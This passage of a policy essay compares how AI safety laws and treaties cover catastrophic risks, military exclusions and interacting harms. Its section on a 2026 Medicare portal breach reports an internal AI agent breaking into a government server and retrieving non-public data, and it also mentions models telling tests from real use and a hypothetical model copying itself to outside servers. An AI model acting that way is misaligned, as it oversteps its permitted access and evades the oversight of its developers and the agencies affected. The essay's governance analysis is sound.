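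- **California's SB 53.** AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws at Georgetown University, gives the full text. Since January 2026 large developers have had to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.
- **New York's RAISE Act.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets similar duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
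- **Illinois's SB 315.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly independent audits, which start in 2028.
- **The Council of Europe convention.** The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, drew up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds the states that ratify it.

### Six risks in five texts

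In the table, "duty" means a company or government must assess or reduce that particular risk. "Mention" means the text names the risk, or something close to it, without requiring specific action.

| Risk | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Duty: Measure 2.1(2), Appendix 1.4(1) | Duty: §22757.11(c)(1)(A), §22757.12 | Duty: §1420(3)(a)(i), §1421 | Duty: Sections 5 and 10 | Nothing |
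| Large cyberattacks | Duty: Measure 2.1(2), Appendix 1.4(3) | Duty, if the model acts unsupervised: §22757.11(c)(1)(B) | Duty, if the model acts unsupervised: §1420(3)(a)(ii) | Duty, if the model acts unsupervised: Section 5 | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Duty: Measure 2.1(2), Appendix 1.4(2) | Duty: §22757.11(c)(1)(C) | Duty: §1420(3)(a)(iii) | Duty: Section 5 | Nothing specific; general duty of oversight in Article 8 |
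| Military escalation | Nothing | Nothing; §22757.11(c)(2)(B) excludes lawful federal activity | Nothing; same exclusion in §1420(3)(b)(ii) | Nothing; same exclusion in Section 5 | Nothing; Article 3(4) excludes national defence |
| Seizure of power by a few | Mention: Appendix 1.1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Duty: Article 5(1) |
| Gradual loss of human influence, including through mass job loss | Mention: Appendix 1.1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Mention: preamble |

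Thirteen of the 30 cells contain a duty, and 12 of those are in the top three rows. This count makes agreement look wider than it is, because there are in substance only three approaches: the EU's, the American states' and the Council of Europe's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois adopted it almost word for word.

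The states' definition requires that a model contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

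The definition therefore treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. It covers the risk of a model coaching a terrorist through making a nerve agent, but not that of criminals directing a model step by step in an attack that shuts down a hospital network. However great the damage, that attack is excluded because people supervised it. The EU code does cover such attacks, because its entry on cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

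On the seizure of power, the EU code lists "concentration of power" among some 15 examples that companies will draw on when they compile their own lists of possible risks. A company has to consider it but may conclude that its model does not pose this risk. By contrast, every signatory must assess four specified risks: the three at the top of the table and harmful manipulation. Manipulating voters or officials is one way to gain power, so this requirement partly covers the seizure of power. The New York law requires privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company (§1428). The state therefore learns who controls a powerful model, though the law does not provide for any use of this information.

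The rules mention workers mainly in passing. The code lists "economic security" as another example, and the convention's preamble encourages attention to "employment and labour". SB 53 gives union representatives three of the 14 seats on a public body, but that body plans a state-owned computing cluster and has no part in judging catastrophic risk. A slow loss of human influence could not meet the states' definition, because it would not happen in a single incident.

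### What other government documents discuss

Five texts are a small sample, and researchers have looked at much larger ones. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs the AGORA archive, describes a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's ratings. The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used a model to classify more than 950. In its later ratings, the Initiative found little coverage of either the concentration of power or the economic and cultural devaluation of human work.

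*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined the 684 US federal documents in the collection with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it discussed the risk in a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if it set out measures in detail, usually for at least a paragraph. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. Documents that mentioned a neglected risk, such as the devaluation of human effort, seldom covered it in detail.

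Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 for finance, for example, would be converted to (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. If 20 of 100 documents on that risk mentioned finance, the gap would be 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Finance and healthcare had less coverage than their vulnerability would suggest, while public administration and national security had a lot. Because the calculation subtracts a percentage from an opinion, only the ranking of sectors is meaningful, as Hung and colleagues accept.

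National security ranks high in the study, although the texts in the table exclude much of it. This is partly because the study counts documents about a sector regardless of what they say about its dangers. MIT's list of 24 risks has no separate entry for military escalation, and a document could discuss military AI at length without mentioning escalation.

The collection is also limited because it mixes enacted laws with proposals and leaves out most general laws, such as those on murder, banking or unfair dismissal, which apply whether or not a machine was involved. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a gap but does not establish one. Six documents are also too few to give much confidence in a classifier applied to a thousand. The broad pattern of more attention to attacks and technical failures than to power and work is more believable, because it matches the wording of the five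 texts.

Experts who advise governments have narrowed their scope too. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, the labour market and loss of control. The February 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. It kept labour and loss of control but dropped the sections on bias, privacy, the environment and market concentration.

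Both editions concluded that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. The 2026 edition added that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less informative. On labour, the first edition relied mostly on forecasts. The second cited early data, which showed no clear effect on total employment but weaker demand for some young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It also had a new section on human autonomy, including whether people who rely on AI lose some of their judgement. The report therefore moved away from the concerns of AI ethics researchers but came closer to addressing the gradual loss of human influence, which the laws hardly mention.

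### How scope clauses make gaps

A scope clause defines what a law or treaty covers and what it leaves out. Legislators usually write one for a good reason, such as sparing small companies paperwork, but the clause can end up excluding a dangerous activity.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the amount at which the EU begins to presume that a model poses systemic risk. Most of SB 53's duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

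The words "single incident" seem to exclude harm that accumulates. If an AI system stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would approach the threshold. A court might treat the whole campaign as one incident, but the text does not settle this. California and New York also do not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, while Illinois leaves the question open. If an AI-driven market crash emptied pension funds, little of the loss would therefore count toward the threshold in California or New York.

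The reporting rules also often leave out near misses. Under the state laws, a developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. If staff shut the model down before anyone is hurt, the developer has to report the event only if, outside a test, the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Accident investigators in other industries learn a great deal from events in which nobody died. The EU code handles near misses better, because a company may have to review its whole safety plan after one.

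The convention mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. This is a large omission for loss-of-control risk, since a company may run a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and to send the state a summary, normally every three months.

### The military exclusion

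The widest exclusion in these texts is in Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that sells the same general model to the public must still assess it, but military use is not one of the four specified risks.

The American state laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. New York and Illinois define a developer as a nongovernmental person or group, so neither state's law would apply to the armed forces if they trained a frontier model themselves.

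The convention has separate exclusions for national security and national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the first a "blanket exemption" that applies to any type of body, which would include private contractors. That is a little too strong, because governments may still choose to apply the treaty to security uses, and they must respect international law either way. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council of Europe's Statute, which excluded defence from the organisation's work in 1949. The gap in the 2024 treaty therefore comes from a much older division of labour.

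Governments made a similar choice when they limited the UN's new scientific panel on AI to non-military uses. There are practical arguments for leaving out military uses. A state legislature has no authority over the federal armed forces, much of the information is secret, and some governments would refuse to join a treaty that restricted their weapons. The law of war also applies to armies whatever software they use, but it mostly deals with how soldiers choose and attack targets. It does not require anyone to test beforehand whether AI advice might push two governments towards a wider war.

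### The strike on a school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so commanders had little time to look again at all of them. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school, since many analysts work at once and may have prepared some targets weeks earlier.

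The cause of the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

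These accounts can all be true. If an old database listed the building as military, an analyst with a paper map might have made the same mistake. The use of AI would still be partly to blame if the system presented the error as more certain than it was, or if it sped up targeting so much that nobody had time to check. Only the targeting records could show which of these happened.

None of the five texts offered a way to find out:

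- **California.** SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. The deaths exceeded its threshold of 50, but a model would also have had to act without meaningful supervision or evade control, and by Amodei's account a person decided. Even then, the state's attorney general would have had to show that a federal military operation was unlawful.
- **New York and Illinois.** Both laws take effect in 2027 and have the same exclusion.
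- **The EU.** The code concerns the makers of models, and the AI Act exempts purely military systems.
- **The convention.** The United States had signed it but not ratified it, and it does not cover national defence in any case.

The law of war did apply. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions to check that a target is military, and it holds commanders responsible whether or not a computer advised them. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but it was written mainly for weapons that select and attack targets themselves, whereas Maven suggests targets to people.

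The strike was not a catastrophe on the scale considered here. It matters because the same exclusions would apply if two nuclear-armed states used such systems against each other, and an investigation nine months later would then be of little use.

### From a named risk to a power to act

A law can mention a risk without giving anyone the means to reduce it. Its effect depends on who has to look for the danger, who checks their work and what happens if they fail.

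| Text | Who assesses the risk | Who else checks | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, with the AI Act | The company, before release | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office | Fine the company, or restrict or recall the model |
| California SB 53 | The company | The emergency services office reviews incident reports | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
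| New York RAISE Act | The company | A new office in the state's financial regulator reviews incident reports | Sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Council of Europe convention | Each government | A body that the government chooses, and a conference of members | No fines |

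Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the California law because its enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Akerman likewise finds that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan. Illinois's audits are meant to fix this, but they do not give the state power to judge which models are good or bad. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to decide. Disclosure offers less protection against catastrophic risk, because people can die in an attack that a model made possible even if they never use it, whereas investors can refuse to buy a share.

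The state laws turn a company's promises into obligations. Suppose a developer publishes a plan to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, then releases one. The attorney general can sue over the broken promise. If the plan had said only that the developer would "take chemical risks seriously", there would be little to sue over. This gives developers a reason to write vague plans, although New York reduces the problem by requiring them to describe their methods "in detail". The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer.

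The EU's rules go furthest. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it must show the AI Office its unredacted safety plan. Its evaluators should normally have at least 20 working days for each assessment. The Commission can take a model off the European market under the AI Act. But these powers apply to the provider's duties, so they help little with risks the provider can decide are not its concern, such as mass job loss.

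The convention has the opposite weakness. Article 5, the only duty in the table aimed at a seizure of power, requires governments to protect the separation of powers and the independence of judges. It would be useful against a company or a party outside government, but if the people trying to seize power already ran the government, they would be responsible for carrying out the duty. Other members could object at the conference, and citizens could complain to a national body if it was still independent.

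### Did a narrower law cover more?

Dividing AI concerns into separate policy fields seems to cause gaps, but it may also have improved coverage, because a bill on one subject can pass where a more ambitious one fails. California appears to be an example. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe harm from advanced models. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the country's first safety law for such models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel".

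SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53 but almost as specialised, since it also left out bias and jobs. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, none of which SB 53 requires. It also covered a few more dangers, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that humans carry out with precise instructions from an AI. A general clause covered other harms of similar gravity.

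Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, has the same limit. The veto and the signature are therefore better evidence that lighter duties make a bill easier to pass than that a narrower subject does. This evidence is limited, because both decisions were one governor's, and between them a working group he had appointed gave him a policy to endorse.

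Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence for specialisation. A senator filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026, and by 29 May the bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no comparable audit requirement, though SB 1047 would have included one. A modest first law seems to have made one of the stricter duties acceptable within two years, just as governments started with a limited Montreal Protocol and later tightened it.

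Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. Keeping catastrophic risk separate from these issues also mattered, because specialists in catastrophic risk had their own definition ready and three states could adopt it without settling disputes over the other issues.

The EU's AI Act shows that a broad law can pass. It regulates both hiring software and the most advanced models, and gives officials stronger powers over those models than any American state has. Even so, specialists drafted the code's safety chapter, and the firmest duties they wrote cover much the same dangers as the American laws.

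Specialisation has thus improved the rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has done little about the risks in the bottom half of the table. Illinois could add audits without changing the list of risks, but a state that wanted to cover the concentration of power or mass job loss would have to depart from a definition that developers now want to keep uniform.

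## Catastrophic risks that arise between the separate concerns

A legislature could impose a duty for every catastrophic risk it can name and still miss the harm that arises when those risks worsen one another. This interaction risk is the best argument against separate policy fields, because it can be large even if every agency does its job well.

### How interactions change the total

In a hypothetical case, three problems each cause an expected loss of 10, where expected loss is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Each problem has its own agency, which halves that loss to 5. Interactions between the problems cause further losses that no agency reduces.

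| | Weak interactions | Strong interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 30 + 2 = 32 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Loss after each agency halves its own problem | 15 + 2 = 17 | 15 + 30 = 45 |
| Reduction | 47 percent | 25 percent |

The agencies do equally good work in both cases. But when interactions are strong, two-thirds of the remaining loss is nobody's responsibility.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the interaction loss stays fixed. Suppose instead that the harm from each pair of problems is proportional to the product of their sizes. Halving both problems then cuts that harm to a quarter. An interaction loss of 30 falls to 7.5, and the total falls from 60 to 22.5, a reduction of 62.5 percent. Separate agencies would do very well in that case, even though the problems are closely connected. Remedies can also make interactions worse, as the ozone treaty did when it encouraged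 the use of HFCs. If the three agencies' remedies raised the interaction loss from 30 to 45, the total would stay at 60 despite the agencies' work.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Researchers have instead described how AI problems could feed into one another, so the case for large interactions is still mostly theoretical.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the second kind to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major one.

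Her example is set in 2040 and combines five problems that different institutions now handle:

- Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make public debate nearly impossible. Media regulators, election officials and AI ethics researchers deal with this.
- Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. These are matters for security and public health agencies.
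- Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people stop trusting them. Privacy regulators and civil liberties groups work on surveillance.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading makes markets unstable. Labour ministries handle the first problem and financial regulators the second.
- AI systems profile people unfairly, which is the business of courts and civil rights bodies.

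An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer believe official information cannot agree on what has happened, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that none of the five problems would have been existential alone. She calls the separate treatment of social, catastrophic and existential risks "the risk fragmentation problem" and thinks it can let danger build up unnoticed.

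The method comes from systems analysis, and Kasirzadeh cites Forrester's work on world models. Critics could rerun Forrester's models, but Kasirzadeh offers a narrative and acknowledges that researchers still need to build simulations to test it.

Evidence for the individual links is uneven. Engineers have studied how one failed power station can bring down others, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. Both examples involve tightly connected machines. There is much less evidence for the slower links, for instance that years of surveillance and deepfakes would stop people from cooperating after a blackout.

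Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible, since world output passed its 2019 level in 2021. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions at once. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to build better monitoring, but she leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie. Unless those thresholds are known, it would be hard to tell a dangerous build-up from ordinary trouble.

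Specialists could also do more in her scenario than she suggests. A security agency that kept the attackers out of the power grids would prevent this sequence of events without consulting anyone about jobs or privacy. But if society really had become so fragile, a financial crash or an epidemic might set off a similar collapse later.

### From lost jobs to lost political influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither a takeover nor a sudden collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. People exert control through voting and consumer choice, but also, less obviously, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles, this less obvious form of control weakens, even if nobody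 intends it to.

The path from lost jobs to lost political influence runs roughly as follows.

| Step | Who deals with it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with AI, and wages shrink as a share of income | Labour ministries and unions | By early 2026, weaker demand for some young workers but no clear effect on total employment |
| Strikes and boycotts lose their force | Unions and consumer groups | Follows from the first step unless people have other income |
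| Governments raise most of their revenue from AI profits | Finance ministries | States that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens |
| Automated police and armies replace people who could refuse orders | Defence and interior ministries | Past rulers needed people to enforce their orders, but no government has replaced them on this scale |
| Elections continue but have little effect on what governments do | Election officials, courts and AI ethics researchers | None yet |

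The third step is easy to miss, as another example with partly invented numbers shows. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. Suppose owners of capital receive the other 40 percent and the government taxes both at 25 percent. For every 100 units of income, it collects 15 from wages and 10 from capital. If AI takes over most work and wages fall to 20 of those units, the government collects 5 from wages and 20 from capital, so the total is still 25. The finance ministry has no shortfall, but most of its revenue now comes from the owners of AI systems.

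Kulveit and colleagues describe how a remedy for lost jobs would weaken people's political position. A labour ministry might reasonably respond to mass unemployment with generous income support. People would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Giving people shares that they own outright might reduce this dependence, because a government could not withdraw shares as easily as a monthly payment. A labour ministry would be unlikely to consider this if its only task was to replace lost wages.

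Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them used to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas by themselves. The changes could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby against limits on it. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

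The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, though it was one long before it found the oil and its citizens still pay high taxes. Retired people in many countries have considerable political influence, largely because they vote, which counts against the idea that people without jobs must lose theirs. This example is less reassuring if a government with automated security forces could safely ignore an election.

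The theory is also hard to test. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. Rising wages would therefore not be reassuring, and falling wages would also fit the theory. They propose better indicators, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says they describe a society that slides into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real people organise, strike and change their minds. Some evidence supports him. American video game performers won control over digital copies of themselves, and unions helped to defeat a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. But he overstates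 his case, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and redistribution before arguing that these could move the problem elsewhere.

Opposition to AI can also create risks. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before anyone builds it, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Such a conflict could start with fears about jobs and grow into a threat to public order, so it would not fall within the concerns of any one of the four AI communities.

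### Racing, theft and misuse

Some AI safety researchers describe a shorter chain of events. AI companies race to release more powerful models, one of them saves money on information security, a thief steals its model, and someone uses it in an attack. Different people are responsible for each step. Competition authorities have some influence over the race but little reason to slow it, because they normally want more rivalry. Security staff and intelligence agencies try to prevent the theft. The police would respond to an attack, with health officials if it involved a pathogen.

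Racing could do harm in other ways. Researchers in a hurry might mistake a general improvement in a model's abilities for progress in controlling it. An arms race could put AI systems in charge of weapons, so that a loss of control would kill more people. AI-enabled cyberattacks could also make war more likely.

The later steps in the theft scenario are easier to defend than the first. A stolen model plainly helps someone who could not have built one, unless a comparable model can be downloaded. The first step, that racing weakens security, is less clear, because a leading company has a strong reason to protect a model its rivals would like to copy. The security lapses that Casar and other members of Congress asked about happened during intense competition, but that does not prove competition caused them.

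In this kind of chain, one specialist agency can reduce the interaction by itself, contrary to the assumption in the first calculation. Suppose the yearly chance of a theft is 4 percent and the chance that the thief then carries out a serious attack is 5 percent. The combined chance is 0.2 percent. A security team that halves the chance of theft also halves the combined risk, without help from competition authorities or the police. Coordination matters more when many routes lead to the same harm, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, or when the remedy for one problem worsens another, as with income support.

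### Why a sudden loss of control may need specialists

Interaction risk is a weaker argument for coordination if the most likely catastrophe is sudden. If a company's most capable model were secretly copying itself to outside servers, the people most able to help would be the few who could interpret the model's behaviour, find the copies and shut them down. They would need the authority to act within hours, and a committee that also included labour and civil rights officials would probably slow them down.

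Kasirzadeh's own proposals partly support this view. For decisive risks, she recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She thinks safety researchers should give both kinds equal attention. How to divide funding between them depends on which kind of catastrophe is more likely, and no one has a reliable estimate of that.

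Even the best specialists cannot respond to a system that has acted outside its instructions until someone tells them about it, which took about three months in a 2026 Australian case.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running training exercises to rate its models, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). One of its internal AI agents, without the usual safeguards of public models, had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

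The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. It also retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

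| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
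| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials have all learned of the breach | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it found in a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to contact Services Australia. During that time, OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server, but the agency responsible for the server apparently did not, and someone else could have exploited it.

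The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, partly because of how people had classified the event. OpenAI described it as a "security vulnerability" and emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia found the email in a daily check and began checking that the vulnerability was real, which is sensible for an ordinary tip because it may be mistaken. But OpenAI had also written that one of its models had found and used the vulnerability, and the AI Safety Institute had reason to want to know that at once, whether or not the vulnerability was still open.

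Several sets of rules applied to some part of the incident, but none clearly obliged OpenAI to report it. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report a breach of personal information they hold if it is likely to cause serious harm. Here the data belonged to Services Australia, and apparently none of it was personal. *Transparency, accountability and data protection* (Hall, 2026) argues that such a breach might well fall below the British reporting threshold, which leaves much to the organisation's judgement. Hall prefers the American rule for health data, which requires public notice within 60 days of any breach that affects more than 500 people. That rule would not have required notice here either if no patient's data was involved.

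Cybersecurity rules mostly place duties on the organisations that might be attacked. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* tells Australian government agencies that they must protect themselves against advanced AI. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency may be able to make other organisations disclose breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. Those powers would probably not cover a breach in which the intruder took no identifiers.

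Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Australia, but the offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended. No person chose the target in this case. Some Australian AI experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

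Australia had no AI law requiring companies to report breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the government, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Privacy, cybersecurity and AI safety each had an office in Canberra, but none of them covered the duty to report.

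In November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by his department (PM&C). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the AI Safety Institute, the signals intelligence agency and Services Australia among the other participants. The review brought AI safety and cybersecurity officials together, but the list does not include the privacy regulator.

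One recommendation is to "consider" compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when AI systems misbehave. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty by itself and sets no start date. Albanese has promised to make reporting compulsory in a bill planned for 2027, which would also set up an AI regulator. Another recommendation is to consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that causes harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

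The incident is good evidence that news of an AI failure can be delayed between institutions, but weak evidence about catastrophe. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the events do not resemble the long sequences that Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues describe. The incident also doesn't prove that one agency for every AI concern would have been faster, since 83 of the 92 days passed before anyone in the government had received a message. A reporting deadline, with a list of offices to notify, could shorten the delays after a breach is found while leaving the specialists where they are, but it could not have shortened the first 54 days, before the company had found the breach. If an agent had left itself a way back into the controls of a power grid, the grid's operator would have had to discover this on its own during that time.

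## Attempts to bring separated concerns back together

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government put AI safety and cybersecurity officials into one review. The United Nations tried to join separate policy fields on a far larger scale in 2015, when it adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals on subjects including poverty, health, work, climate and oceans. Researchers have since measured how the goals affected the organisations involved.

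### The Sustainable Development Goals

Governments called the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) "integrated and indivisible". *The SDGs as integrating force in global governance?* (Bogers, Biermann and colleagues, 2023) explains that one aim was to unite many varied international organisations behind a shared agenda. The Brundtland commission had hoped for something similar in 1987.

The same research group had already checked whether this was happening. In *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a network of 276 international organizations* (2022), Bogers, Biermann and colleagues used a web crawler to collect more than 1.5 million hyperlinks between the organisations' websites, which they treated as a sign of who dealt with whom. Suppose that 40% of links from organisations working on poverty led to others in the same field before 2015, and 50% did afterwards. If the field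 had not grown, it would have turned inwards.

According to the Global Goals Project's *The SDGs are strengthening organizational silos*, silos grew stronger over the study period, 2012 to 2019, both around the 17 Sustainable Development Goals and around the broader economic, social and environmental groupings. In Utrecht University's *SDGs have strengthened silos in network of international organisations*, however, Maya Bogers reports that silos inside the UN system weakened, so the goals "may have had their intended effect" there.

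Hyperlinks are an imperfect measure of cooperation, because adding one takes almost no effort and officials can work together for years without linking to each other's websites. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the same organisations without the goals, so the silos might have hardened anyway. The finding does not depend on hyperlinks alone, though, because *Sustainable Development Goals fail to advance policy integration* analysed the text on the websites of 159 international organisations and reached the conclusion in its title.

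The goals may even have helped keep the fields apart, because an organisation could show its support by adopting the one goal that matched its existing work. UN agencies were under more pressure to work across fields, since they answer to largely the same governments and a secretary-general can ask them to cooperate. This explanation would fit the history of the World Bank, which changed when its largest shareholder insisted, but it cannot be confirmed from the hyperlinks.

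*International organisations as ‘custodians’ of the sustainable development goals?* (Driel, Biermann and colleagues, 2022) studied the 44 agencies that look after the statistics for the goals. It found that fragmentation weakened coordination, though other factors affected how much. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), a review led by Frank Biermann of more than 3,000 studies, found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and organisations talk about development, and had rarely led to new laws or budgets. A shared list of aims can therefore give separate fields a common language without changing their work much.

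### The polycrisis

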